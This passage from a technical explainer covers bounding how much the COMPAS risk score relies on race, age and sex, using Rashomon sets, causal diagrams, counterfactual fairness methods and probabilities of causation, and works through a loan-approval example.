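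Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score, and possibly none, and that they matter less than the admissible variables. The two ranges don't overlap, but their 95% intervals do, between 1.62 and 1.73, so the ranking is a little less certain than it looks. They also shuffle race and sex together and give no separate range for race.

"Modest" may understate the upper end. Suppose that a well-fitting imitation adds a fixed number of points for Black defendants, that they make up half the sample, and that sex has no effect. At a reliance of 1.56, the gap between a Black defendant's score and that of an otherwise identical defendant who is not Black would be about 1.06 times the imitation's typical error. At the reference model's 1.09, the gap would be about 0.42 times the typical error. Such gaps look small when expressed as reliance because reliance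 is a ratio of squared errors.

### Whether any imitation relies on race as COMPAS does

The range covers COMPAS only if the class contains a well-fitting model that relies on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS. This is a weaker assumption than that COMPAS itself belongs to the class, since two quite different formulas can rely on race and sex to the same degree. But no one can check it without COMPAS's formula.

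Given all its inputs, COMPAS reproduces its own scores with no error, so calculating its model reliance would mean dividing by zero. The range therefore makes more sense as a bound for the average COMPAS score among people who share the same five recorded facts. Fisher and colleagues mention the option of subtracting the two errors instead of dividing them, which avoids the division by zero.

The assumption fails if the class is too rigid. For example, if a score were high for the youngest and oldest defendants and low in between, with ages spread evenly around the middle, every straight-line model would have a reliance on age of exactly 1, even if the score depended only on age.

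Fisher and colleagues tested a milder version of this failure in simulations. They generated outcomes from two correlated variables and noise, and fitted only straight-line models while increasing the curvature of the true relationship from a setting of 0 to 0.5. The intervals were meant to contain the true reliance at least 95% of the time. Intervals from the Rashomon set met that target up to a setting of 0.3, where ordinary intervals from a single fitted model were already starting to fail. At 0.4 and above, both kinds failed. The Rashomon intervals were typically two to four times as wide as the ordinary ones.

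The failures occurred because the straight-line class no longer had a well-fitting model with the right reliance. Sampling error was not the cause, since at least 95.9% of the intervals in every scenario contained the true range for that class. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the intervals shrank around a wrong answer.

Kernel regression is much more flexible than a straight line, so this failure is less likely for COMPAS. But Fisher and colleagues restricted how sharply predictions in the class could vary, so no model in it, however badly it fits, can have a reliance on the admissible variables above 3.61. That is also the upper end of the reported range. They acknowledge that COMPAS may rely on age, priors and the charge more than this.

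The more recent *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt a range from one model class. It searched for well-fitting models across several classes, including decision trees, neural networks, support vector machines and boosted trees (which add up many small trees). One test used the Broward data with every feature converted to yes or no, and scaled importance so that each model's most important feature scored 1. One feature made from the number of priors scored near 0 or near 1 in most models from a Rashomon set of small decision trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in most models from the mixed set.

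These figures suggest that the range of 1.00 to 1.56 could shift if someone added other kinds of model. They don't correct the range, because they come from classifiers rather than imitations of the COMPAS score. The definition of model class reliance already allows a class that mixes kinds of model, but computing the exact extremes is practical for only some kinds.

### Proxies and missing answers

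Since the published equation for the violent score has no term for race, "reliance on race" must mean more than the effect of a race field. Fisher and colleagues define their target as reliance on race, sex, or proxies for either that are missing from the data. A proxy for race is any variable statistically related to it. For example, a model that imitates COMPAS without a defendant's answers about work can use race as a partial substitute for them.

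This captures a missing proxy only to the extent that race predicts it. Suppose a score consisted entirely of answers about work and had a correlation of 0.3 with race. The best linear imitation of that score using race would have a reliance on race of about 1.20. An auditor might call that modest, although the entire score would come from the proxy.

Variables in the data can also be proxies for race. The study counts priors as admissible, but if police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a defendant's priors partly reflect race. Shuffling the race column doesn't remove that influence. Fisher and colleagues concede that the line between admissible and inadmissible variables is often unclear, citing prior misdemeanour convictions as an example.

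They also propose a conditional version of reliance, which shuffles a variable only among people who match on all the others. In the arrests example, the imitation that predicts 0.5A + 0.5C has a conditional reliance of 1 on convictions, because among people with the same number of arrests, convictions carry no information about the score. The conditional measure suits an auditor who wants to know what race adds once priors are known, but not one who suspects the priors themselves, because it removes whatever information race and priors share.

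*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to missing inputs. Suppose the only missing input is whether a person has a job. The full model then consists of two sub-models, one for people with jobs and one for people without. If the auditor can name an error that neither sub-model would exceed when applied to everyone, and the model class contains both sub-models, then both must be in the Rashomon set with that error as its limit. The lowest and highest reliance in this larger set then bound the reliance of both sub-models. The auditor must widen the range again, because people with and without jobs may differ in other ways that affect how much a variable matters.

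They tested this on four datasets, including 6,907 COMPAS records. They split each dataset in two, fitted a different decision tree to each half, replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions and then hid which half each record came from. Since they had built the full model, they knew its true reliance on every variable. Their bounds contained the true reliance at least 80% of the time, as intended, but only when they applied all the corrections. However, they also supplied the correct values for the error limit and for the difference between the groups, both of which a real auditor would have to guess.

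The guesses can change the bounds a great deal. In the same paper's study of loan repayment, an outside credit score was important to every well-fitting model of the recorded data, the best of which was 71% accurate. Once the researchers allowed for a missing feature whose sub-models were only 68% accurate, the lower bound on the credit score's importance fell to zero. The range for race and sex in COMPAS already starts at no reliance, so the only change a similar allowance could make is to raise the upper end. Donnelly and colleagues aim to describe the true relationship between facts and outcomes, not a particular hidden model. An auditor could replace the outcomes with the hidden model's outputs, but so far the method handles only classification, so the auditor would first have to convert COMPAS scores into categories such as high and low risk.

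### Predicting crime is a different task

A range for one group of variables doesn't show how reliance on one variable trades off against reliance on another. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2020) list each well-fitting model's reliance on every variable. They call the collection of these lists a variable importance cloud and plot it two variables at a time. For 7,214 Broward defendants, the cloud of logistic regressions includes models that don't rely on race at all. Reliance on race goes up to about 1.05 and reliance on prior record up to about 1.13, but not in the same model. Race tends to matter only in models that rely less on prior record, and the same pattern appears among small decision trees.

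Dong and Rudin present this as a check on ProPublica, which inferred from one model in which race mattered that COMPAS depends on race or its proxies. They object that another model might explain the scores equally well without race. The objection is sound, but their experiment doesn't test it, because their models predict whether people reoffended within two years, not their COMPAS scores. The cloud shows that a developer could predict reoffending about as well without using race, but not that Northpointe did so.

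The data have weaknesses too. The file of 7,214 records contains too many reoffenders, and the study reduces age to whether a defendant was under 20, which may be why reliance on age never exceeds about 1.05. The lower end of 1.00 found by Fisher and colleagues supports the objection better, since their models do predict the score.

Anyone with an interest in the result has the same freedom to choose among models. The owner of COMPAS could present an imitation with a reliance of 1.00 on race and sex, a critic could present one with a reliance of 1.56, and both would fit within the tolerance. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this risk "explanation hackability" and proposes measuring it by how many well-fitting models agree that a feature is important. Reporting the whole range removes the temptation to pick a convenient model, but people could still be tempted to pick a convenient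 model class or tolerance.

A set of plausible models can also help an auditor who can query the model. An owner who knows about an audit may alter the model's answers to make it look fair. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor first specifies which models she could reasonably expect for the task, then judges how likely the owner is to have manipulated the answers. The Broward scores are less likely to have been manipulated this way, because COMPAS produced them for ordinary use before ProPublica asked for them.

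### Why the range cannot settle one defendant's case

Model reliance is an average over everyone in the data, so it can be low even when the effect on a few people is large. Suppose an imitation's mean squared error is 4, and changing a defendant's race would move its prediction by 4 points for only 20 people in every 1,000. If half the defendants are Black, shuffling race among them all gives about half of those 20 people a different race. The mean squared error rises from 4 to 4.16, so reliance is 1.04. The measure also ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether race raised or lowered a defendant's score.

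Cohort Shapley is an alternative that gives each defendant an individual figure. It uses only recorded scores and compares their averages across groups of people who resemble the defendant in different respects. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) applies it to COMPAS and cites as an advantage that it can assess fairness by race even when race was not an input. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) concedes that attributing importance to a variable the model never used is controversial, but considers it essential for work on fairness. The resulting figure describes how scores differ among similar people, not what score COMPAS would have given the defendant if facts about the defendant had been different.

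Fisher and colleagues point out that a Rashomon set can bound other properties of well-fitting models, including the prediction for one set of facts. An auditor could use it to find the largest and smallest change in a prediction when one input changes. In the arrests example with a 10% tolerance, raising convictions by one standard deviation could change the prediction by −0.51 to +0.51, although the true change is zero. These limits cover the hidden model only if the class contains a well-fitting model that matches it for this defendant and this change. That is a much stricter requirement than matching its average reliance. Where the file has few similar people, a model can be wrong about them and still fit well overall, so the limits depend mostly on which shapes of model the analyst allowed.

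## Bounding the effect of a different race, age or sex with a causal diagram

Fisher and colleagues estimated how far a good imitation of COMPAS could rely on race, but someone who suspects discrimination usually wants to know whether the same defendant would have got a lower score if he had been white. If he had been, he might also have lived elsewhere, met the police less often and had fewer arrests, all of which would have affected his score. To bound the answer, an auditor needs a causal diagram as well as the records. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses a causal diagram to compute ranges for the effects of race, age and sex on the Broward scores.

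### Counterfactual fairness and the parts of a gap

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the definition that much of this research uses. A model is counterfactually fair to a person if each output would have been equally likely had the person's protected attribute, such as race or sex, been different. Write A for the attribute, X for the other recorded facts and Y(a) for the output the person would have got with attribute a. For a person with facts x and attribute a, the definition requires, for every other value a′ and every output y:

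P[Y(a′) = y | X = x, A = a] = P[Y(a) = y | X = x, A = a]

The counterfactual effect is the difference between the two sides. The facts after the bar pick out the people in question, but those facts can change in the counterfactual. If a different race would have meant fewer arrests, the left side allows for fewer arrests. Rho and colleagues introduce the definition with a question that holds every other attribute fixed. That question describes an input change, which can have a different answer.

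An auditor who knew every function in the structural causal model could compute the left side as in the school-funding example, by working out the background factors from the recorded facts, changing the attribute and recalculating everything that depends on it. Kusner and colleagues concede that specifying the functions is a strong assumption. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) adds that in general nobody can test this assumption, because two sets of functions can predict the same result for every experiment and still give different answers about what would have happened to the same person.

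An auditor may also want to know why two groups get different scores. Suppose a model rates 20 percentage points more of group 1 than of group 0 as high risk, for three reasons:

- The formula itself adds 10 points to the chance of a high rating for members of group 1. This is the direct effect.
- Police stop members of group 1 more often, which raises the share with more than two prior offences from 30% to 50%. Having more than two priors adds 30 points to the chance of a high rating, so the indirect effect is 6 points.
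- In group 1, 60% come from a county that keeps fuller criminal records, compared with 40% in group 0. Coming from that county adds 20 points to anyone's chance of a high rating, so this accounts for 4 points. It is the spurious effect, because birthplace influences both group membership and the score.

Let W stand for the mediators, the factors that the attribute influences and that in turn influence the score. W(1) is the value W would take if the person belonged to group 1.

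Direct effect = P[Y(1, W(0)) = 1] − P[Y(0) = 1]

Indirect effect = P[Y(0, W(1)) = 1] − P[Y(0) = 1]

Spurious effect = P[Y(0) = 1 | A = 1] − P[Y(0) = 1 | A = 0]

The direct and indirect effects compare the same people under different conditions, and an auditor can average them over everyone or over one group. The spurious effect compares different people, and is the gap that would remain between the two groups if everyone had attribute 0.

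### Replacing background factors with a list of types

A causal diagram shows which factors influence the score, but it doesn't specify the functions that relate them. The unrecorded factors could be anything from childhood poverty to an interviewer's mood, and each could take infinitely many values. To find every answer compatible with the records, an auditor would apparently have to search infinitely many causal models.

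Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl found a way around this in 1994, and *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies it to fairness. In the example of the 1,000 loan applicants, each applicant can respond to the income band in only four ways, no matter how many unrecorded factors the lender's model uses: approved in both bands, in neither, only in A or only in B. Applicants who respond the same way are interchangeable for this question, even if they differ in many unrecorded respects. The auditor can therefore replace all the background factors with a label for which of these four types an applicant is. Unrecorded factors may also influence which band someone is in, so the mix of types can differ between the bands. This leaves eight unknown numbers, one for each type in each band.

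The records limit these numbers, because the 240 people the model approved in band B must be "both" or "only B", and the 360 it rejected there must be "neither" or "only A". If everyone were in band A, the model would approve the 280 people it already approved there, plus everyone in band B who is "both" or "only A". The total could range from 280, if the 240 are all "only B" and the 360 are all "neither", to 880, if the 240 are all "both" and the 360 are all "only A". This gives the no-assumption bounds of 28% and 88%. If an auditor assumes monotonicity, there are no "only B" applicants, and the minimum rises to 520.

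Larger diagrams need longer lists of possible responses. A yes-or-no output with two yes-or-no inputs can respond in 16 ways, and one with three inputs can respond in 256. If one background factor influences several variables, each of its states must specify a response for each variable, so the counts multiply. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) gives an example with three yes-or-no variables, where Z influences X and X influences Y. Z has no recorded causes, so it can respond in 2 ways, while X and Y can each respond in 4. A background factor linked to all three needs 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 states.

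Balke and Pearl had justified searching only models with finitely many background states, but only for particular diagrams. Zhang and colleagues prove that this shortcut works for every causal diagram if each recorded variable has finitely many values. For any model that fits the diagram, there is another with finitely many background states that gives the same answer to every counterfactual query about the recorded variables, so the restricted search gives the same bounds as a search of all models.

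### Finding the lowest and highest answers

The search is now an optimisation problem. The unknowns are the shares of people in each state, and the auditor looks for the shares that make the effect as small or as large as possible while satisfying equations derived from the records. In the loan example every equation is a sum, so this is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. If the diagram contains several independent background factors, the probability of a combination of states is a product of shares, and the equations become polynomials. Zhang and colleagues show that solving the resulting problem still gives sharp bounds, but the time required can grow exponentially.

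A program that starts from one compatible model and searches for more extreme ones may stop too early and report a range that is too narrow. *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a program called autobounds, which divides the possible shares into regions. For each region, it solves an easier problem whose answer is at least as extreme as that of any model in the region. It discards the regions that cannot widen the range it has already found and subdivides the others. The reported range starts too wide and shrinks, so a user who runs out of time still has a range that contains every compatible answer, along with a limit on how much narrower it could get.

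A user of autobounds supplies the question, the diagram, any further assumptions and the data. The program also reports when the assumptions contradict the data. *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* (Cooper, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) found such a contradiction in a published study of bombing in the Vietnam War. It also re-examined a study of racial bias in police use of force, and found that the study's conclusions depended more on an assumption about bias in whom officers stop than on one about how force varies between kinds of encounter. An auditor could use the same procedure to find which arrow in a diagram is responsible for a finding.

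### What independent background factors contribute

The width of the range depends heavily on whether hidden factors may influence several variables at once. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in another paper called *Counterfactual Fairness*, assume that none do, so each variable has its own independent background factor. Even then, the data don't always determine a single answer if the facts that pick out the person include a mediator. For example, an auditor asking about a young defendant with many priors can see how many priors older defendants have, but not how many this defendant would have had if older.

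Because the mediator's value is unknown, Wu, Zhang and Wu try its most and least favourable values. Suppose 20% of older defendants with few priors get a high score, compared with 50% of those with many. If a young defendant with many priors had been older, their chance of a high score would have been between 20% and 50%.

The linear program in *PC-Fairness* also uses the frequency of each mediator value. Suppose 60% of young defendants and 90% of older ones have many priors. If all the young defendants had been older, at most 10% would have had few priors, so at least five-sixths of those with many priors would still have had many. The chance of a high score is then between 45% and 50%.

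This makes a large difference in simulated data, where the true answers are known:

| Effect in the simulated data | True value | Range from the earlier methods | Range from the linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along selected paths, everyone | 0.179 | −0.261 to 0.266 | 0.177 to 0.184 |
| All paths, profile 1 | 0.344 | 0.088 to 0.505 | 0.088 to 0.505 |
| All paths, profile 2 | −0.056 | −0.438 to −0.021 | −0.078 to −0.021 |
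| All paths, profile 3 | 0.232 | −0.119 to 0.298 | 0.128 to 0.285 |
| All paths, profile 4 | 0.080 | −0.210 to 0.207 | 0.011 to 0.150 |

*PC-Fairness* counts a decision as fair if the effect is within 0.1 of zero. By that standard, the linear program shows that the decisions are fair to people with profile 2, which the earlier range was too wide to establish.

The same paper then adds a hidden factor that influences every variable, and the ranges become almost useless. For one profile, the true effect is 0.151 and the range runs from −0.455 to 0.545. All four ranges in that test are exactly 1 wide. The effect is an unknown probability minus a known one, so a width of 1 means the diagram and the data did not narrow the unknown probability, which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

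Stronger assumptions can give a single answer, but that answer may be wrong. As one remedy, Kusner and colleagues propose assuming that each variable is a function of its causes plus noise. The classifiers that Wu, Zhang and Wu built this way on simulated data were not counterfactually fair.

### The COMPAS diagram

Rho and colleagues allow hidden common causes, which is more realistic for criminal records. They reduce every variable to two values: African-American or not, over or under 30, male or female, felony or misdemeanour, more than two priors or not, and a COMPAS score above 5 or not.

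Rho and colleagues inferred part of the diagram from the data, using an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference. It tests which variables are statistically unrelated once others are held constant, and rules out diagrams that conflict with the results. Several diagrams usually remain, so the researchers narrowed them down by assuming that no protected attribute influences another, that priors and charges don't influence protected attributes, and that the current charge doesn't influence earlier offences. They allowed hidden common causes wherever the test results didn't rule them out, and ended with one diagram.

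Rho and colleagues then drew models at random instead of solving for the extremes. Their method is a form of Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown in turn, given the current values of the others. In each round, the computer assigns every defendant a background state that could have produced that defendant's record. It draws functions that match the records, draws new shares for the states and calculates the effect in the resulting model. They discarded the first 2,000 rounds, and their interval contains the middle 95% of the effects from the next 4,000. In a test on one simulated dataset of 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects, but one dataset can't show how often they would.

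The table below gives the results in percentage points. Value 1 means African-American, over 30 or male. The gap is the share of that group with a high score minus the share of the other group with a high score.

| Attribute | Observed gap | Direct effect of switching from 1 to 0 | Indirect effect of switching from 0 to 1 | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
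| Age | −20.2 | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Sex | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The direct and indirect effects here are averages over the people with value 1. The observed gap equals the spurious effect plus the indirect effect minus the direct effect. The direct effect has a minus sign because it is for a switch in the opposite direction.

### The result for race

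The zeros for race come from the diagram, which has no chain of arrows from race to the score. If that is right, changing a person's race would not change the score, so the whole observed gap must be spurious. The spurious effect in these records is therefore 25.4 points, by subtraction, and the interval of 23.5 to 27.7 adds only sampling error. The interval is 4.2 points wide, close to the 4.3 to 4.6 points of an ordinary 95% confidence interval for a gap of this size in a file of 6,000 to 7,000 people split about evenly by race.

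The 25 points are the difference between two groups of people who also differ in ways other than race. Rho and colleagues describe the result as the increase in a person's chance of a high score if that person had been African-American, but under their own diagram a white defendant's chance would have stayed exactly the same. They recognise this when they report that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race.

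The missing arrows are also hard to defend. When Rho and colleagues introduce causal diagrams, their example has an arrow from race to prior record, because a judge may treat the same conduct more strictly depending on the defendant's race. The COMPAS diagram has no path from race through priors to the score, though much of the dispute about COMPAS is over whether such a path exists. Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious effect can still be unfair, since an algorithm could infer a defendant's postcode and use it against Black defendants. But where people live now can't have caused their race. If race influences where people live, the arrow runs from race to postcode, and the effect through postcode is indirect.

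An auditor could instead report the range across all plausible diagrams. Rho and colleagues' method accepts several diagrams and pools the results with equal weight, although they used only one for COMPAS. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, 2026) bounds counterfactual effects when the directions of some arrows are unknown, without listing every possible diagram. If race could influence priors, the indirect effect would no longer be zero by assumption, and the range for race would probably be much wider.

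### Conflicting results for age and sex

Both results for age suggest that COMPAS gives lower scores to older people, which agrees with the minus sign on age in Northpointe's equation for the violent score. The results appear to conflict partly because they describe switches in opposite directions. The table has a positive direct effect for switching people over 30 to under 30, while elsewhere the paper reports −23.5 to 0.1 points for the reverse switch.

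Other results have the opposite sign. Among defendants under 30 with more than two priors, the counterfactual effect of being over 30 is an increase of 2.9 to 36.7 points for those facing a misdemeanour charge and 1.2 to 25.4 points for those facing a felony charge. Rho and colleagues say this doesn't necessarily contradict the negative direct effect. The counterfactual effect also includes changes in priors and charges, which may explain the increase in the misdemeanour group but can't explain it in the felony group. Defendants in the felony group are already in the higher category for both, so a change in age could only leave them there or move them down. Their chance of a high score could rise only if COMPAS scored them higher for being older, or if a shorter record or lesser charge raised the score.

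The effect along the arrow from age to score is also mostly positive averaged over everyone, at −0.4 to 9.8 points. The effect through priors is similarly inconsistent. It is 5.1 to 24.3 points averaged over everyone, but the table gives a negative indirect effect for people over 30. Differences between the groups, or the additional path through the charge, might explain some of these reversals, but Rho and colleagues don't show this.

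The sampler may be the problem. It did not converge for defendants under 30 with two or fewer priors, so the paper gives no counterfactual effect of age for them. Even the observed age gap, −20.2 points in the records, ranges from −34.0 to −14.1 in the sampled models. That range is about 20 points wide, and sampling error would explain only about 5. The paper also gives two widths for the spurious effect of age, 41.7 points in the text and 57.7 in the table. The published equation and the lowest scores at each age are better evidence that COMPAS scores fall with age.

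Reducing age to two values also causes problems. On the curve that Rudin and colleagues fitted to the general score, a 19-year-old gets 0.56 more raw points than a 29-year-old, but this coding puts both in the same age group. It puts a 29-year-old and a 31-year-old in different groups, although the 29-year-old gets only 0.11 more points.

A similar problem affects the results for sex. The diagram has no arrow from sex to the score, although Loomis had complained in court that COMPAS used gender. Rho and colleagues report that being male would tend to raise the score of a woman with few priors and lower that of a woman with more than two. The coding alone could produce this pattern, because if sex acts mainly through priors, a woman in the lower category can only move up and one in the higher category can only move down.

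### Why a 95% interval is not a worst case

Unlike sharp bounds, Rho and colleagues' intervals leave out the most extreme 5% of the sampled models. How often a model appears in the sample depends on a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before seeing the data. With most questions, more data gradually outweigh the prior, but not here, because the data can't distinguish between models that fit them equally well.

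The loan file contains no evidence about the approval rate that band B applicants would have had in band A. An analyst who considers every rate equally likely gets a 95% interval of 29.5% to 86.5% for the share approved if everyone were in band A. Another analyst, who expects the missing rate to be near one half and uses a bell-shaped prior, Beta(20, 20), gets an interval of about 49% to 67%. Both intervals are narrower than the sharp bounds of 28% and 88%, and ten million more records in the same proportions would not change either one.

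In the COMPAS study the prior is harder to judge, because Rho and colleagues assign probabilities to background states and functions, not to the effect itself. They used 20 states for each background factor in the race model, although 17 would have been enough. The extra states can't change the sharp bounds, but they can affect how often the sampler draws each answer.

In their earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues show that the 100% interval, which leaves nothing out, approaches the sharp bounds as the data grow, provided that the prior rules out no possible answer. Rho and colleagues suggest approximating the worst case with the smallest and largest sampled effects. But Duarte and colleagues warn that searching from inside the bounds, as this does, can give a range that is too narrow. A few thousand draws could easily miss a rare combination of states.

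Kim, Cho and Lee (2026) consider worst-case ranges often too wide to be useful, so in *Beyond Bounds* they calculate the probability that a model is counterfactually fair under an explicitly stated prior. The compatible models form a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid in many dimensions. Their algorithm moves through the polytope at random, and the probability is the proportion of models it encounters that are fair, weighted by the prior.

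A probability is easier to act on than a wide range, but it can depend entirely on the prior. In the loan example, the probability that more than 70% would have been approved in band A is 30% for the first analyst and less than 1% for the second. Kim and colleagues offer their probability as a complement to worst-case bounds. An auditor who reports such a probability should also give the bounds, and should repeat the calculation with a prior the model's owner would choose and one a critic would choose.

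### Outputs that can take any value

All these methods work only when the output has a limited number of possible values. The raw COMPAS score can take any value, and a defendant may reasonably ask what his raw score would have been. *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) proves that the answer to such a question can be completely unconstrained, even when there is no confounding and every function is smooth.

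Suppose an auditor knows the full distribution of scores at two ages and divides each into ten equal groups. The fifth group at one age is a tenth of the population, so its members could all be in the top tenth at the other age, or all in the bottom tenth. With a hundred groups, the members of any one group could all be in the top or bottom hundredth. As the groups shrink towards a single exact score, the possible averages for one group at the other age widen to cover the whole range of scores.

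Melnychuk and colleagues construct two models, each with two background factors. Both models produce the same distribution of outcomes without treatment, ranging from −1 to 1, and the same distribution with treatment, ranging from 0 to 2, so no experiment that records only outcomes and treatment could tell them apart. But for an untreated person whose outcome was 0, the expected outcome with treatment is 1 in one model and about 1.114 in the other.

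Their remedy limits how sharply the functions can curve. Each outcome corresponds to a set of combinations of background factors, like a contour line on a map, and the analyst sets a maximum curvature for these lines. A maximum of zero gives a single answer of the kind earlier methods assumed, while allowing unlimited curvature gives no information. The analyst must choose a value in between, and data on treatment and outcomes can't show which value is right.

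Rho and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only whether a score is above 5, since both categories contain many people. But their results can't show whether a different race, age or sex would have changed a defendant's score from 10 to 6.

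## Bounding whether a rejected loan applicant would have been approved

The lender's model rejected 360 of the 600 applicants in income band B, the lower band. The earlier range of 28% to 88% is for the share of all 1,000 applicants the model would have approved if everyone had been in band A. But 640 of those applicants were already in band A or were approved despite being in band B. A rejected applicant from band B cares about how many of the other 360 the model would have approved in band A.

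### Necessary and sufficient causes

Judea Pearl gave this question a precise form in 1999. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a cause would have produced an outcome in cases that had neither. Here the cause is being in band A and the outcome is approval, so it is the share of rejected band B applicants whom the model would have approved in band A. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, in cases that had both. Here it is the share of approved band A applicants whom the model would have rejected in band B. With z for the actual band, y for the actual output and y(A) for the output in band A:

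Sufficiency = P[y(A) = 1 | z = B, y = 0]

Necessity = P[y(B) = 0 | z = A, y = 1]

Both describe groups. If the model is deterministic, each applicant either would or would not have got the loan, and a sufficiency of 50% means that half of the 360 would have.

### From no information to exactly 50%

In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), a paper first published in 2000, Jin Tian and Pearl derived sharp bounds on both quantities. They used linear programming, but for the loan file counting is enough. Let N be the number of approvals if all 1,000 applicants were in band A. These consist of the 280 people already approved there, K of the 240 approved in band B who would keep their approval, and S of the 360 rejected who would gain one:

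S = N − 280 − K

Since K is between 0 and 240, S is between N − 520 and N − 280. It also can't be below 0 or above 360. Dividing by 360 gives the bounds on sufficiency, which in general form are:

Lower bound = the larger of 0 and {P[y(A) = 1] − P[y = 1]} / P[z = B, y = 0]

Upper bound = the smaller of 1 and {P[y(A) = 1] − P[z = A, y = 1]} / P[z = B, y = 0]

From the records alone, N could be anything from 280 to 880, so S could be anything from 0 to 360. The chance that a rejected band B applicant would have been approved in band A is therefore between 0 and 100%.

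If there is no confounding, band B applicants would have had the same 70% approval rate in band A as the people already there. So 420 of the 600 would have been approved, and N is 700. S is then between 180 and 360, so the range is 50% to 100%. The upper end requires a strange model that would approve all 360 rejected applicants in band A but only 60 of the 240 approved ones, so the other 180 would be rejected because their income was higher.

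Monotonicity rules out such losses. K must then be 240, S is 180, and the answer is exactly 50%.

| Assumption | Rejected in band B, would be approved in A | Approved in band A, would be rejected in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Monotonicity | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| No confounding | 50% to 100% | 43% to 86% |
| Monotonicity, and band B applicants no better placed | 0% to 50% | 0% to 43% |
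| Monotonicity and no confounding | 50% | 43% |

Monotonicity alone raised the lower bound for all applicants from 28% to 52%, but it doesn't change the bounds for rejected applicants, because it only determines what would have happened to people who already had a loan. The fourth row uses the weaker assumption about the applicants from the earlier example, under which N is at most 700. This makes 50% the highest possible answer instead of the lowest. For the earlier model that uses only debt, the true answer is 0.

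The necessity column is relevant to a rule of thumb in American courts, which have often held an exposure responsible for a harm if it more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, doubling the risk guarantees a necessity of at least 50%. But necessity can also exceed 50% when the risk less than doubles. Approval is only 1.75 times as common in band A as in band B, yet being in band A could have been necessary for up to 86% of the approvals in that band.

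### What a second source of data adds

The bounds also show what an auditor gains from learning N. Suppose the owner runs the model and discloses only that it would approve 600 of the 1,000 applicants if all were in band A. S is then between 80 and 320, so between 22% and 89% of the rejected applicants would have been approved. This result requires trusting the owner's figure, but it requires no assumption about confounding. If the auditor also assumes monotonicity, the share is exactly 22%.

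Tian and Pearl use the example of an invented drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people who took it died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't. Among people who chose for themselves whether to take it, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The experiment implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug, and the 28 non-users who died already account for all of them. Both users who died would therefore have lived without it. The experiment alone would suggest a probability of necessity of 12.5%, but the two sources together give 100%.

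More columns can also narrow the range, even though more rows cannot. Suppose the loan file also shows who has savings, and half the people in each band do. Assume no confounding within each group:

| Band B applicants | Approved in B | Approval rate of similar people in A | Rejected applicants who would gain a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 with savings | 200 | 90% | 70 to 100 of 100 |
| 300 without savings | 40 | 50% | 110 to 150 of 260 |

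In total, between 180 and 250 of the 360 would have received a loan. The upper bound falls from 100% to 69%, even without assuming monotonicity. Rejected applicants with savings learn more than before, because their range is 70% to 100%.

Splitting the file makes each group smaller, and these bounds already have larger sampling errors than the approval rates they are calculated from. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) works out how much data the bounds need using the delta method, a standard way to approximate how sampling error carries through a formula. In the loan file, this method gives the 50% bound a margin of about 8 points either way, compared with 4.5 points for the 70% approval rate. For groups with too few records, *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes predicting the bounds from groups that have enough.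 An auditor who does this must also assume that the small groups follow the same pattern as the large ones.

Two other recent papers extend the original setting. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) covers cases where the analyst knows only part of the diagram. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for features and outcomes with more than two values. Suppose 80% of applicants would get a full loan if their income were in the top band, 70% would get a small loan if it were in the middle band, and 90% would be rejected if it were in the bottom band. Then all three would be true of at least 40% of applicants and at most 70%.

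These figures don't establish whether a rejected applicant should reapply after a pay rise. Tian and Pearl's bounds apply to future decisions only if the background factors stay constant. They consider this assumption reasonable for a patient's physical constitution but less so for economic systems, where outside conditions keep changing. By the time the applicant reapplies, the lender may have retrained its model or tightened its standards.

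### LEWIS

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, built these probabilities into a system called LEWIS. It gives each attribute a necessity score, a sufficiency score and a combined score, which is the share of people who would get the good outcome with one value of the attribute and the bad outcome with another. Users can compute the scores for everyone, for a group or for one person. In the demonstration, a rejected applicant, Maeve, has a sufficiency score of 28% for the purpose of the loan, which means there was a 28% chance of approval if the purpose had been furniture. An approved applicant, Irrfan, has a necessity score of 53% for credit history. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses the same form of explanation and also scores it by the probability of sufficiency.

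With two possible values, LEWIS's bounds are those of Tian and Pearl, computed within the chosen group. With three or more, the lower bound drops, because people with other values may account for some of the extra approvals. For a change from x′ to x, the bounds on sufficiency are:

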